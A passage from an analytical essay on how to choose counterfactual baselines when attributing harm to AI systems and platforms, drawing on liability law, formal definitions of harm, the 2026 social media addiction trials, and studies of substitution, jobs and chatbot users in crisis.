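The four conditions apply only once somebody has drawn up the list of parties, so they can't settle who belongs on it. A court might list companies by ownership, so that a firm can't change its bill by reorganising, and leave out anyone who wasn't at fault. Both choices are sensible, but they need reasons from outside the formula. Without an agreed list, double counting can also return. A developer's report and an app maker's report might each include the full 60 units, much as an oil company and a motorist can both count the emissions from the same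 litre of petrol.

### Bills and accounts

Shares work best for dividing compensation for harm that has already happened. If the neighbours suffered 80 units of harm last year, three payments of 26.7 compensate them in full, and the operators owe the money whether or not they stay open. Shares are less suited to deciding whether an app should stay open next year, because closing one would still prevent only 5 units of harm, and users would lose 8 units of benefit.

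The two are no longer separate if operators expect a similar bill every year. Suppose the water company in the earlier example charges every household $110, an equal share of its total costs. A household that values the connection at $50 will refuse it, although connecting it would cost only $10. The company recovers its costs but loses customers it could serve at a gain. Similarly, a charge that compensates every victim may keep out a new AI system that would have done more good than harm.

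Public accounts need shares that add up, so that readers can total them without double counting. But one operator's share is a poor measure of its progress. When the town had two apps, each had a share of 37.5. When the third arrived, those shares fell to 26.7, while the harm to the neighbours rose from 75 to 80. The first two operators could each have announced a 29% reduction in harm without changing anything. Anyone who publishes such shares should publish the total beside them.

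*Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* makes a similar distinction about the County Health Rankings, which weight social and economic factors at 40%, health behaviours at 30%, clinical care at 20% and the physical environment at 10%. The paper accepts such weights for ranking places, provided users admit that the weights reflect value judgements, but calls them unsuitable for evidence-informed policy. A health department can't work out how many lives a new clinic would save from the 20% weight for clinical care. Similarly, an operator can't use a net share of −6.7 to decide whether to close her app. She has to compare the town with and without it.

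## Comparing with what the operator should have done

An operator who compares the town with and without her app leaves out another possibility, running the app more carefully. On the fifth position, the right baseline is a town where the app still runs and its rivals are unchanged, but the operator has taken the precautions she should have.

Suppose the operator of the third app could have added a filter that refuses most requests for humiliating pictures of real people. It would also block some harmless jokes, so her users would lose a little. With both rivals running as before, her options are:

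| Third app | Benefit added | Harm added | Balance added | Town's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −23 |
| Running without a filter | 8 | 5 | +3 | −20 |
| Running with the filter | 7 | 1 | +6 | −17 |
| Running with a very strict filter | 4 | 0 | +4 | −19 |

The app she deployed has no filter. It passes by 3 when compared with a town without the app, but fails by 3 when compared with a version that has the ordinary filter. Comparing it only with having no app would miss this failure, because a careless app may still be better than none.

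The verdict is harsher, but the operator is held responsible for less harm. The neighbours suffer 80 units with the deployed app and would have suffered 76 with the filter, so she is responsible for 4 units, although her marginal contribution was 5. Even a careful operator would have added the remaining unit, and on this view nobody is at fault for it.

The right standard may be less strict than the safest version. The very strict filter prevents every fake the app would add, but it burdens users so much that the town is better off with the ordinary filter. An analyst who looked only at harm would choose the strict filter as the standard and attribute all 5 units to the operator.

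### Safer designs in product law

American product liability law has long made comparisons of this kind. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes two tests that California courts use to decide whether a design is defective. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, the risk-benefit test, the court asks whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, considering whether a safer alternative was feasible and available and what it would have cost.

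Lawyers call that safer version a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a company sells 10,000 saws, and a guard costing $10 per saw would have prevented two injuries that cost the victims $100,000 each. The company could have avoided $200,000 of harm for $100,000, so it should have fitted the guard. If the guard would have prevented only one such injury for every 40,000 saws, the company would have spent $400,000 to avoid $100,000 of harm, and leaving the guard off would be reasonable. Neither conclusion changes if rivals also sell saws without guards, because the comparison is with a better saw from the same company.

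### Defaults in definitions of harm

Computer scientists have built similar comparisons into formal definitions of harm. In simplified form, the measure in *Counterfactual harm* is

$$\text{harm of } a = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\}\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is what the operator did, $\bar a$ is the default action, and $U$ is how well the affected person fares under each. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaged over every way things might have gone, counting zero wherever they would have been no better off. In the town, if the default is the app with the ordinary filter and no neighbour is better off without it, the total harm is 4.

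In the paper's medical examples, the default depends on a person's duties. A doctor who fails to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require harms the patient, because the doctor's default is to treat. A bystander with no duty of care who also does nothing merely fails to benefit the patient, because the bystander's default is not to treat. This holds even if the patient dies in both cases and would have been equally easy to save.

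*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under this definition, an act harms someone if it causes them to end up below the default level and worse off than under some alternative act. The paper's example is a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, the default includes the tip, so the customer harms the waiter. In countries where nobody expects a tip, the customer does not harm the waiter because the default doesn't include one.

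This difference affects careful people whose actions turn out badly. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the measured harm is zero because the doctor followed them. They find this plainly wrong. *Counterfactual harm* avoids this result by comparing with no treatment when the question is whether the drug itself hurt the patient. The same choice of baseline arises for an operator who installed the filter and whose app still produced a few fakes. The people in those fakes were harmed compared with a life without humiliating fakes, even though the operator caused no harm compared with what she should have done.

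Beckers and colleagues can also handle preemption, which the marginal comparison could not. Their test of causation lets an analyst change the act while keeping some other facts as they actually were. For the noon fake, the analyst removes the first app's image but keeps the fact that the second app never made one. The neighbour is then unharmed, so the first app's image caused the harm, even though the harasser would otherwise have used the second app an hour later.

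This solution can find too many causes. *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't. If the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, they conclude that the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The formula above avoids this mistake, but without further restrictions it also finds no harm in the noon fake if the second app would have made an equally bad one.

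### Which driver to compare with a driverless car

People who agree on a definition can still disagree about which options the operator had. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a driverless car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a motorway. Its design allows a human driver 10 seconds to take over, so it doesn't alert Bob, who is inside. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have.

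The manufacturer compares hitting the fence with doing nothing, and concludes that the car spared Bob something worse. Bob compares it with being alerted by the car, and claims he could then have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the car harmed Bob in both comparisons if the default is that he is uninjured. But the alternative would have left him better off only in Bob's comparison, and only if he is right that he could have swerved safely. The definition doesn't determine whether the manufacturer should have built the car to alert him.

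Judging a whole driverless fleet requires choosing which drivers to compare it with. In a hypothetical example, average human drivers cause 4 injury crashes per million miles, attentive and sober drivers cause 2, and the fleet causes 3. Over 100 million miles, the fleet causes 100 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would, but 100 more than attentive and sober drivers would.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is a sensible benchmark for deciding whether to allow the fleet, provided the drivers the fleet replaces are typical. If the fleet mainly replaces professional taxi drivers, their crash rate matters more. An attentive driver is a better comparison for assigning blame, because a woman who hits a cyclist while texting can't defend herself by showing that the average driver sometimes texts too.

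Even the attentive driver may be too lenient a standard for a manufacturer. If the company had tested a software update that would have cut the rate to 1 crash per million miles, but left it out to save a little money, its cars could beat every human benchmark and still be less safe than they should have been.

An average can also hide harm to one person. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than people do but misses one patient's operable tumour. After he dies, his family compares the outcome with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under this policy should count. The hospital's comparison is relevant to whether it should keep using the system, but the family wants to know whether the system harmed this patient.

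Regulators sometimes use the existing system as the standard. Under the European transport rule that Williams and colleagues cited, for instance, a railway that installs new signalling must show that the new system is at least as safe as comparable signalling already in use.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a new AI system against the process it would replace. In its case study, two people score each application for funding or a contract, and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two with an AI system. Nobody knows which past decisions were correct, so the method treats the human process as tolerable and measures how the risks change.

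Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing processes can be inconsistent or biased, and that people often accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong or nothing better exists. In their method, a new system counts as better than the existing process only if it does no worse on any chosen measure and does better on at least one. Otherwise the two can't be ranked without more evidence or further assumptions. This is stricter than requiring the new system to be as safe overall. An overall requirement could allow a car that injures more pedestrians if it protects its passengers better.

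An "at least as good" rule works best for replacements. If every new signalling system replaces an older one and is at least as safe, these replacements can't make the railway more dangerous. But a new app usually operates alongside its rivals instead of replacing them, so three equally safe apps could each pass in turn while total harm rose from 60 to 80. An operator can also pass even if it could easily have done much better than the existing apps.

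### The jury trials over social media

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to judge how Meta and Google's YouTube should have designed and run their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She said the platforms had addicted her and worsened her mental health. As a user, she was not a third party in the economist's sense, but the jury still had to compare what happened with what would have happened if the companies had acted as they should have, which nobody could observe.

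According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the plaintiff's lawyers attacked endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and notifications. Their argument implies an alternative platform that lacks or limits these features. Daily Journal reports that expert witnesses compared the features' effect on the brain to that of gambling machines.

The jury never applied the risk-benefit test, however, because the court had dismissed the product liability claims. It regarded the platforms as services, although SCOCAblog notes that the judge in parallel federal cases allowed that specific features might count as products. On the remaining negligence claims, the jurors completed Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). They found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms,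 and found that a reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned users of the danger. The forms did not require them to describe a safer design, so the answers don't show whether they had in mind an end to autoplay, a daily time limit or something else.

Because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, the court told the jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen. In effect, they had to imagine the same posts and videos on a better-designed platform. In a *Minute Order* (2026) issued before the trial, the judge allowed Meta to argue that content had caused the injuries, but refused to treat the company as immune merely because the harm would not have happened without that content.

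Separating design from content is harder in practice, since a feed only keeps someone scrolling if there is something to see. Both may be necessary for the harm, as the script and the cloned voice were in the phone frauds. Experiments that change how a platform ranks posts can test some features separately, but the jury had to decide one person's case.

Both companies pointed to other explanations. Meta cited K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had spent an average of one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial*, YouTube's lawyer noted that her use of the platform peaked when she was eight.

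None of this excused the companies if their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. According to a legal analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026), a negligent party need not be the sole cause. Under California's standard jury instruction on multiple causes, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. Evidence about her family could still matter if it showed that the platforms had contributed little or nothing.

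CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million and YouTube $900,000. The shares add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial, or for the plaintiff's circumstances at home. The jurors split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on the damages and their division, according to Daily Journal.

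The judge upheld the verdict in June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Both companies appealed in July, as NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports. So far, the verdict establishes that one divided jury thought the companies had fallen short, but not how much better K.G.M. would have fared on a safer platform. A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict in November when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled.

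Some of the other claims concern harm to third parties, including more than 1,000 school districts that have sued over what they spent dealing with social media's effects on their students. According to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026), the first district chosen for trial, in rural Kentucky, was set to receive $27 million in settlements.

### When every operator should have done better

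If several operators neglect the same precaution, testing each one separately can miss most of the harm. Suppose none of the town's three apps has a filter. Adding one to a single app would spare the neighbours only 4 units of harm, because many misusers would switch to the other two. Adding filters to all three would spare them 68. Three separate findings of carelessness would therefore account for only 12 of those 68 units, and the other 56 could not be attributed to any one operator.

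Meta's settlement with nearly every US state in August 2026 partly addresses this problem. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram. The Standard reports that $5 billion of the payment depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements. Some of the design changes, such as limits on daily screen time, also depend on what rivals do, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). These conditions give the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals too. But until the rivals agree, the conditions also leave teenagers with weaker protection than Meta has accepted is possible.

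### Duty and hindsight

Comparing an operator with a more careful version of herself makes it easy to judge her with hindsight. Suppose that before launch she knows of ten possible kinds of misuse, each needing its own filter, and each filter would reduce her users' benefit by 1 unit. One kind will catch on, and its filter would prevent 4 units of harm, but she can't tell which. Installing all ten filters would reduce benefit by 10 units to prevent 4 units of harm. Installing just one would reduce benefit by 1 unit for a one-in-ten chance of preventing 4 units of harm, an expected reduction of only 0.4, so she reasonably installs none.

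The fair comparison uses what the operator knew, or should have found out, at the time. After a year of complaints, everyone knows which filter was needed, so in hindsight it looks as if she refused to give up 1 unit to prevent 4. The Los Angeles verdict forms included this limit in the questions about warnings, where jurors had to decide whether each company knew or should reasonably have known of the danger. If the complaints make the right filter obvious and the operator still doesn't install it, the filtered app becomes the proper standard from then on.

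A deeper objection is that this baseline depends on a judgement about the operator's duty. Someone who thinks she owed her neighbours no filter will take the deployed app as the default and find no harm. Someone who thinks she owed them the ordinary filter will find 4 units of harm, and someone who insists on the strict filter will find 5. None of them can use their figure to prove what she owed, because they assumed it to get the figure.

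Defenders reply that every other default does the same less openly. An analyst who compares the town with a world without apps treats the neighbours as entitled to that world. One who compares it with a world where the rivals keep running treats whatever the rivals would have done as something the neighbours must put up with. *Counterfactual harm* likens this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which depends on what it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues say an advantage of their definition is that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to the choice of default.

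The reply is convincing for blame and compensation but too sweeping for decisions. Closing the app would spare the neighbours 5 units, whatever anyone owes them, and the effects of adding a filter don't depend on duty either. Duty becomes relevant when someone picks one of these options as the default comparison and holds the operator responsible for the difference. Analysts can make that step visible by publishing the results for every feasible option, as in the table of filters, and saying who chose the default and why. This matters even more when an AI system weighs possible harms, because *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that outsiders can't work out from the system's behaviour alone how harmful it takes its decisions to be.

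Meeting the standard also doesn't compensate anyone. If all three operators install the filter, none has done anything wrong, but the neighbours still suffer 12 units of harm. California's courts faced a similar problem when injured consumers struggled to show which step in a long manufacturing process had been careless. SCOCAblog recounts how Justice Roger Traynor argued in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from defective products even without proof of negligence, because it could best guard and insure against them. A town council could go further and make the operators pay for all 12 units even though none of them was at fault.

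## Evidence on whether the harm would have happened anyway

An operator who says "it would have happened without us" is predicting what other people would do. If her app closed or added filters, some of its misusers would do the same harm with a rival app, and the rest would give up or do something less harmful. The town's figures are based on the assumption that if the third app closed, about 81% of the harm in its logs, or 22 of the 27 units, would move to its two rivals. Closing it would then spare the neighbours 5 units while its users lost 8, so the app passes by 3. If only 40% of the harm moved, closing the app would spare the neighbours 16 units for the same loss to its users, and the app would fail by 8.

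### When misusers would switch

Williams and colleagues list conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards against misuse to match a rival's without adding to the total risk. They assume that the two models are equally capable, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Bad actors must know that the rival's riskier model exists, be able to switch to it easily, and get no more help from the two models together than from one. A company that relies on a competitor clause assumes all of this. Williams and colleagues consider the conditions about awareness and switching questionable, and the one about combined use unlikely to hold.

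A terrorist may use the best-known model because information about what other models can do may not be public. If a famous company relaxes its safeguards, it may give a dangerous capability to someone who would never have found it elsewhere. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but a person used to a chatbot may struggle to set up an open model, which can require powerful hardware.

Awareness and switching multiply. Roughly,

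$$\text{share of harm that moves} = a \times s \times r$$

where $a$ is the share of misusers who know of an alternative, $s$ is the share of those who would switch to it, and $r$ is how much harm they would do there compared with before. If 9 in 10 know of an alternative, 9 in 10 of those would switch, and the alternative works equally well, 81% of the harm moves, as in the town. At 7 in 10 for each, only 49% moves. So a company can be right that most misusers know about its rivals, and right that most of those would switch, and still be wrong that most of the harm would happen anyway.

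The formula leaves out harm that needs two models at once, like the phone frauds that combined a script with a cloned voice.

### Harms that nobody goes looking for

Substitution of this kind depends on somebody wanting to do the harm. A chatbot can also give bad health advice, assist a suicide attempt or worsen a user's delusions, and users don't choose a chatbot for its likelihood of doing these things. Williams and colleagues expect this harm to grow with exposure, so a second careless company would add new victims.

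Suppose two companies each have a chatbot with 10 million users. The first company's chatbot causes 1 serious incident a year per million users and its rival's causes 5, for a total of 60 a year. If the first company lowered its safety standard to its rival's, the total would rise to 100. The 40 extra victims would be users of the first company's chatbot, and the rival's chatbot would not have harmed them.

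If the careful company instead closes and all its users move to the careless rival, there will also be 100 incidents. The rival's carelessness is therefore a reason for the careful company to stay open, but it doesn't justify being less careful.

### A trial with 153 novices

The cleanest way to measure what a system adds is to assign access to it at random. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that model part of a virologist's work. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

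Four of those 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a cut of three-quarters in the success rate to an increase of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

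Some of the other results favour the models. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, people who had the models were more likely to succeed. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that people with the models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

A trial like this measures only $r$. The researchers assigned the tools, so they couldn't learn whether people would have known about an alternative or chosen it. Their control group had no language models, so the baseline was a world without the technology. A company that claims its rivals' models would have helped just as much needs a trial in which the control group has those rivals' models.

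People's own guesses about whether the models helped can't replace a control group. Over the eight weeks, participants without the models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while participants with the models became less convinced that the models had helped. The result may also be out of date. Hong and colleagues expect both the models and people's skill with them to improve, and they warn against reading their figures as a worst case.

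### Question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT

Researchers can't randomly withhold ChatGPT from half the world, so they study its wider effects by comparing groups that it affected more with groups that it affected less. Several have looked at public question-and-answer sites. Someone who asks a chatbot instead may get a good answer, but other people lose the chance to find that answer later.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow, a large site for programmers, with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered mathematics, which it then did badly. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the other sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end of April.

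Part of the site's decline would have happened anyway. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, a drop of roughly 7,000 a year. In the six months after the release they fell by another 20,000, of which the old trend would account for about 3,500.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, on matters such as law, money and computers, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the informational communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The confidence interval excludes a relative fall larger than 3.4%.

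They then repeated the calculation at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT didn't exist and the true effect had to be zero. Their most striking result was that communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, lost 18.3% of their posts relative to the hobby communities after the release. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the same communities had been losing about 18% a year on average at the earlier dates, so the study found no detectable effect of the release.

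The number of posts could also have held steady because AI-written posts replaced those of people who left. Ibrahim and Zaki ran samples of posts through AI-text detection software and found that the share of AI-written text had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones. That difference would have to be about 5 points to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit, although the upper end of some of their estimates exceeds that. In 2024 and 2025, posts in the informational communities were up 24% relative to the hobby ones, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun to show AI summaries above its search results, so this later figure can't isolate ChatGPT's effect.

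Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that this kind of drift could account for every published estimate, including the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow. Their case is persuasive for Reddit but weaker for Stack Overflow, because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared sites over the same months and allowed each site its own trend. That method still can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of anything else that changed only at Stack Overflow.

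*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) reports that Burtch, Lee and Chen found fewer questions on Stack Overflow. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, Burtch, Lee and Chen found no decline in Reddit's communities for developers. They explain that people come to those communities partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot can't replace as easily. If so, both findings could be right, and a substitution rate measured on one site may be a poor guide to another.

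### Young workers and remote work

Researchers disagree even more about jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for several million American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the 19% figure is descriptive and doesn't estimate what AI caused.

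*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring, because it makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer experienced people. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, and rankings of jobs on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. The study covers 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts in four countries. When Lambert and Schindler considered AI or remote work alone, high exposure to either predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

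An invented set of 100 occupations shows how AI could get the blame for something it didn't do:

| Exposed to | Occupations | Change in junior share of hires (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and remote work | 40 | −5 |
| Remote work only | 10 | −5 |
| AI only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |

An analyst who sorts these occupations only by exposure to AI finds an average fall of 4 points in the exposed half and 1 point in the unexposed half. She attributes the 3-point difference to AI, which had no effect. She can discover her mistake only by looking at the 20 occupations exposed to either AI or the other cause, but not both.

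Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among jobs that people can't do remotely, employment of young workers still grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. Bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks, for example, are fairly exposed to AI but mostly can't work from home. The team also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The two teams define a junior hire differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role, and they haven't resolved the disagreement.

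The timing of the decline in junior hiring doesn't settle whether it would have happened without AI. The newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to a related worry, that AI-exposed jobs for young people boomed in the pandemic and then merely returned to normal. The relative position of those jobs has dropped by about 30 percentage points since its peak in 2020. About 13 of those points reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The later drop counts against a simple return to normal, but not against a lasting effect of remote work.

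Differences in education further weaken the case that AI caused the harm. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how many graduates each occupation employs, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs falls from 18 points to 9. In one version that also adjusts for interest rates and remote work, it falls to about 5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These adjustments may remove part of AI's effect, because AI may hurt young graduates by replacing what they learned in their courses. But the gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in a national survey (about 2 points) than in the payroll data (13 points).

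The 19% therefore can't be used to measure harm from AI. Some of it would probably have happened anyway, and nobody yet knows how much. The effects of AI and remote work may not even be cleanly separable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If some junior jobs disappeared only because of both, removing either cause would have saved those jobs.

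### Users in crisis

A chatbot company can count how many of its users show signs of suicidal crisis, but that count can't show whether the chatbot caused the harm. Suppose the company has 10 million users and finds such signs in 0.1% of them in a given week, or 10,000 people. A critic might attribute these cases to the chatbot, and the company might reply that these people were already in distress.

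The missing figure is how many of the same people would have been in crisis without the chatbot. A national average is a poor substitute, since the chatbot's users may be younger than the general population and some may have turned to it because they were in crisis. Surveys also often ask about the past year instead of the past week, and software that scans messages will identify different people than a questionnaire would.

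A better comparison group would match the users in age and medical history, and researchers would assess both groups the same way. If 0.08% of the matched group were in crisis in a typical week, the chatbot might account for up to 2,000 of the 10,000 cases. If 0.12% were, the chatbot might be reducing the number of cases.

Even a well-matched comparison can hide harm. Suppose the chatbot persuades 60 people to get help and makes another 20 worse. The comparison would show a net improvement of 40 people, but the 20 who got worse still have a complaint. Under the measure in *Counterfactual harm*, the benefit to the 60 doesn't offset the harm to the 20.

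Deaths are easier to count, but attributing them to the chatbot is no easier. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,000 of the 10 million users would die that way even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have used it shortly before. If the chatbot caused another 20 deaths, the total would rise by 2%, but chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 30 from one year to the next. The lack of a visible rise therefore doesn't rule out deaths caused by the chatbot. A list of users who died doesn't show how many of those deaths it caused. The transcript of one person's conversations may be strong evidence in that person's case, but it can't be used to estimate the total.

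A company could learn more by giving a stronger safeguard to randomly chosen users first and comparing how they fare with users who don't have it yet. This would show how much harm the operator would prevent by doing what it should have done, but not what would happen if the chatbot disappeared.

### Harm caused, hastened or moved

A fall in harm after a system closes can mean several things. Suppose the third app is down for a month, and the town sees 10 fakes instead of the usual 20. What the missing fakes were depends on whether they turn up later or elsewhere:

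| | Town during the outage | Town the month after | Next town during the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of fakes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The app was causing 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| The app was hastening 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| The app was drawing 10 from the next town | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An analyst who looked only at the town during the outage would credit the closure with preventing 10 fakes in every case.

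How much hastening matters depends on the harm. In the biology trial, people with language models finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. A few days may be trivial for a single prank, but a fraud ring that claims 10 victims a month and starts six months early will have 60 extra victims, even if it was certain to start eventually. An early cyberattack may also arrive before defenders have fixed the weakness it exploits. Every killing hastens a death that would have come eventually, so "it would have happened anyway" is no excuse without an estimate of when.

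Harm may shift to different people while the total stays the same. Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, which falls when a beginner loses out on a job to someone more experienced. They estimate that, relative to a job like carpentry, about 1 in 20 new hires of financial analysts has switched from junior to senior in this way.

Harm that moves from one group to another can also distort a comparison between them. For example, two towns might each have 100 scams a year. If the first bans an app and 10 of its scams move to the second, the counts become 90 and 110. A researcher who uses the second town as the control would conclude that the ban prevented 20 scams, although it prevented none.

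If graduates who would have become programmers took less exposed jobs instead, they could similarly inflate the gap for young workers by lowering employment in the more exposed group and raising it in the less exposed one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but a graduate who never entered an exposed job wouldn't count as having switched. They also warn that some jobs may have moved to firms outside their sample.

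### When a system disappears

The most direct test of substitution is to withdraw a system and see what its users do. Italy banned ChatGPT for most of April 2023 over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of software developers in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), output then recovered fairly quickly.

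Many Italians seem to have gone back to ChatGPT itself during the ban, so this may not show successful substitution. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day of the ban and fell back over the next three. Use of Tor bridges, which can also get around a block, stayed high for longer. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, also remained available throughout, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes.

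The ban therefore doesn't show how well people manage without language models, or even without ChatGPT. If 40% of users got around the ban and lost nothing, the average fall of 8.7% would imply a 14.5% fall among the rest. These studies also measured a benefit to users rather than harm to third parties. The same problem could still affect studies of a harmful system's withdrawal, because a quick return to the old level of harm may mean that the withdrawal failed rather than that rivals replaced the system.

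Bans on AI-written answers in some question-and-answer communities provide a different test. In *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2024), Wang and Zheng found that both questions and answers declined after such a ban. If the AI-written answers had merely replaced human ones, people should have filled the gap. Wang and Zheng thought the shortage of answers partly explained the drop in questions.

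To prove full substitution, an operator would need records of harm from before and after she withdrew her system or tightened its filters. The records would have to cover every system her misusers might turn to, include a similar place where nothing changed, and run long enough to catch harm that was only delayed. She could then divide the rise in harm from the other systems by the fall in harm from her own.

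Suppose harm from the third app falls by 27 units when it closes, and harm from its rivals rises by 22, give or take 6. The substitution rate is then between 59% and 104%. The operator's data are consistent with full substitution, but equally consistent with the closure having prevented 11 units of harm, more than the 8 units of benefit that her users lost. She should report the 11-unit upper limit, as Ibrahim and Zaki did when they stated the largest fall their data could not exclude.

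No operator can collect all this evidence alone, because each sees only its own logs. Rivals would have to share theirs, or an outside body would have to collect them. Experiments that pay people to deactivate a social media account avoid part of this problem, because the researchers can follow the same people after they stop using the account.

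## Removing one account, one feed algorithm or a whole platform: evidence from social media

When researchers pay someone to deactivate her social media account, they measure how she fares without it while her friends stay on the platform. The experiment can't show how she would fare if the platform closed for everyone or chose posts differently. People might describe any of these three cases as the world without the system, but experiments on them have given different results.

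Allcott and colleagues found that the median Facebook user wanted to be paid $100 to deactivate their account, yet they and others have found that such platforms can harm users' well-being. Bursztyn and colleagues think both findings can be right, because a person may want a lot of money to leave a platform and still wish it didn't exist.

### Three prices for four weeks

To test this, they surveyed American undergraduates about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram over the next two months. They dropped students who failed attention checks or twice contradicted themselves. That left 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. For comparison, another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps.

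The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the team might pick one student at their university and offer that student money to deactivate for four weeks, with screenshots of app usage as proof. A computer would draw the amount at random. The student would deactivate and receive the full amount if she had asked for less than that, and otherwise would keep her account and receive nothing.

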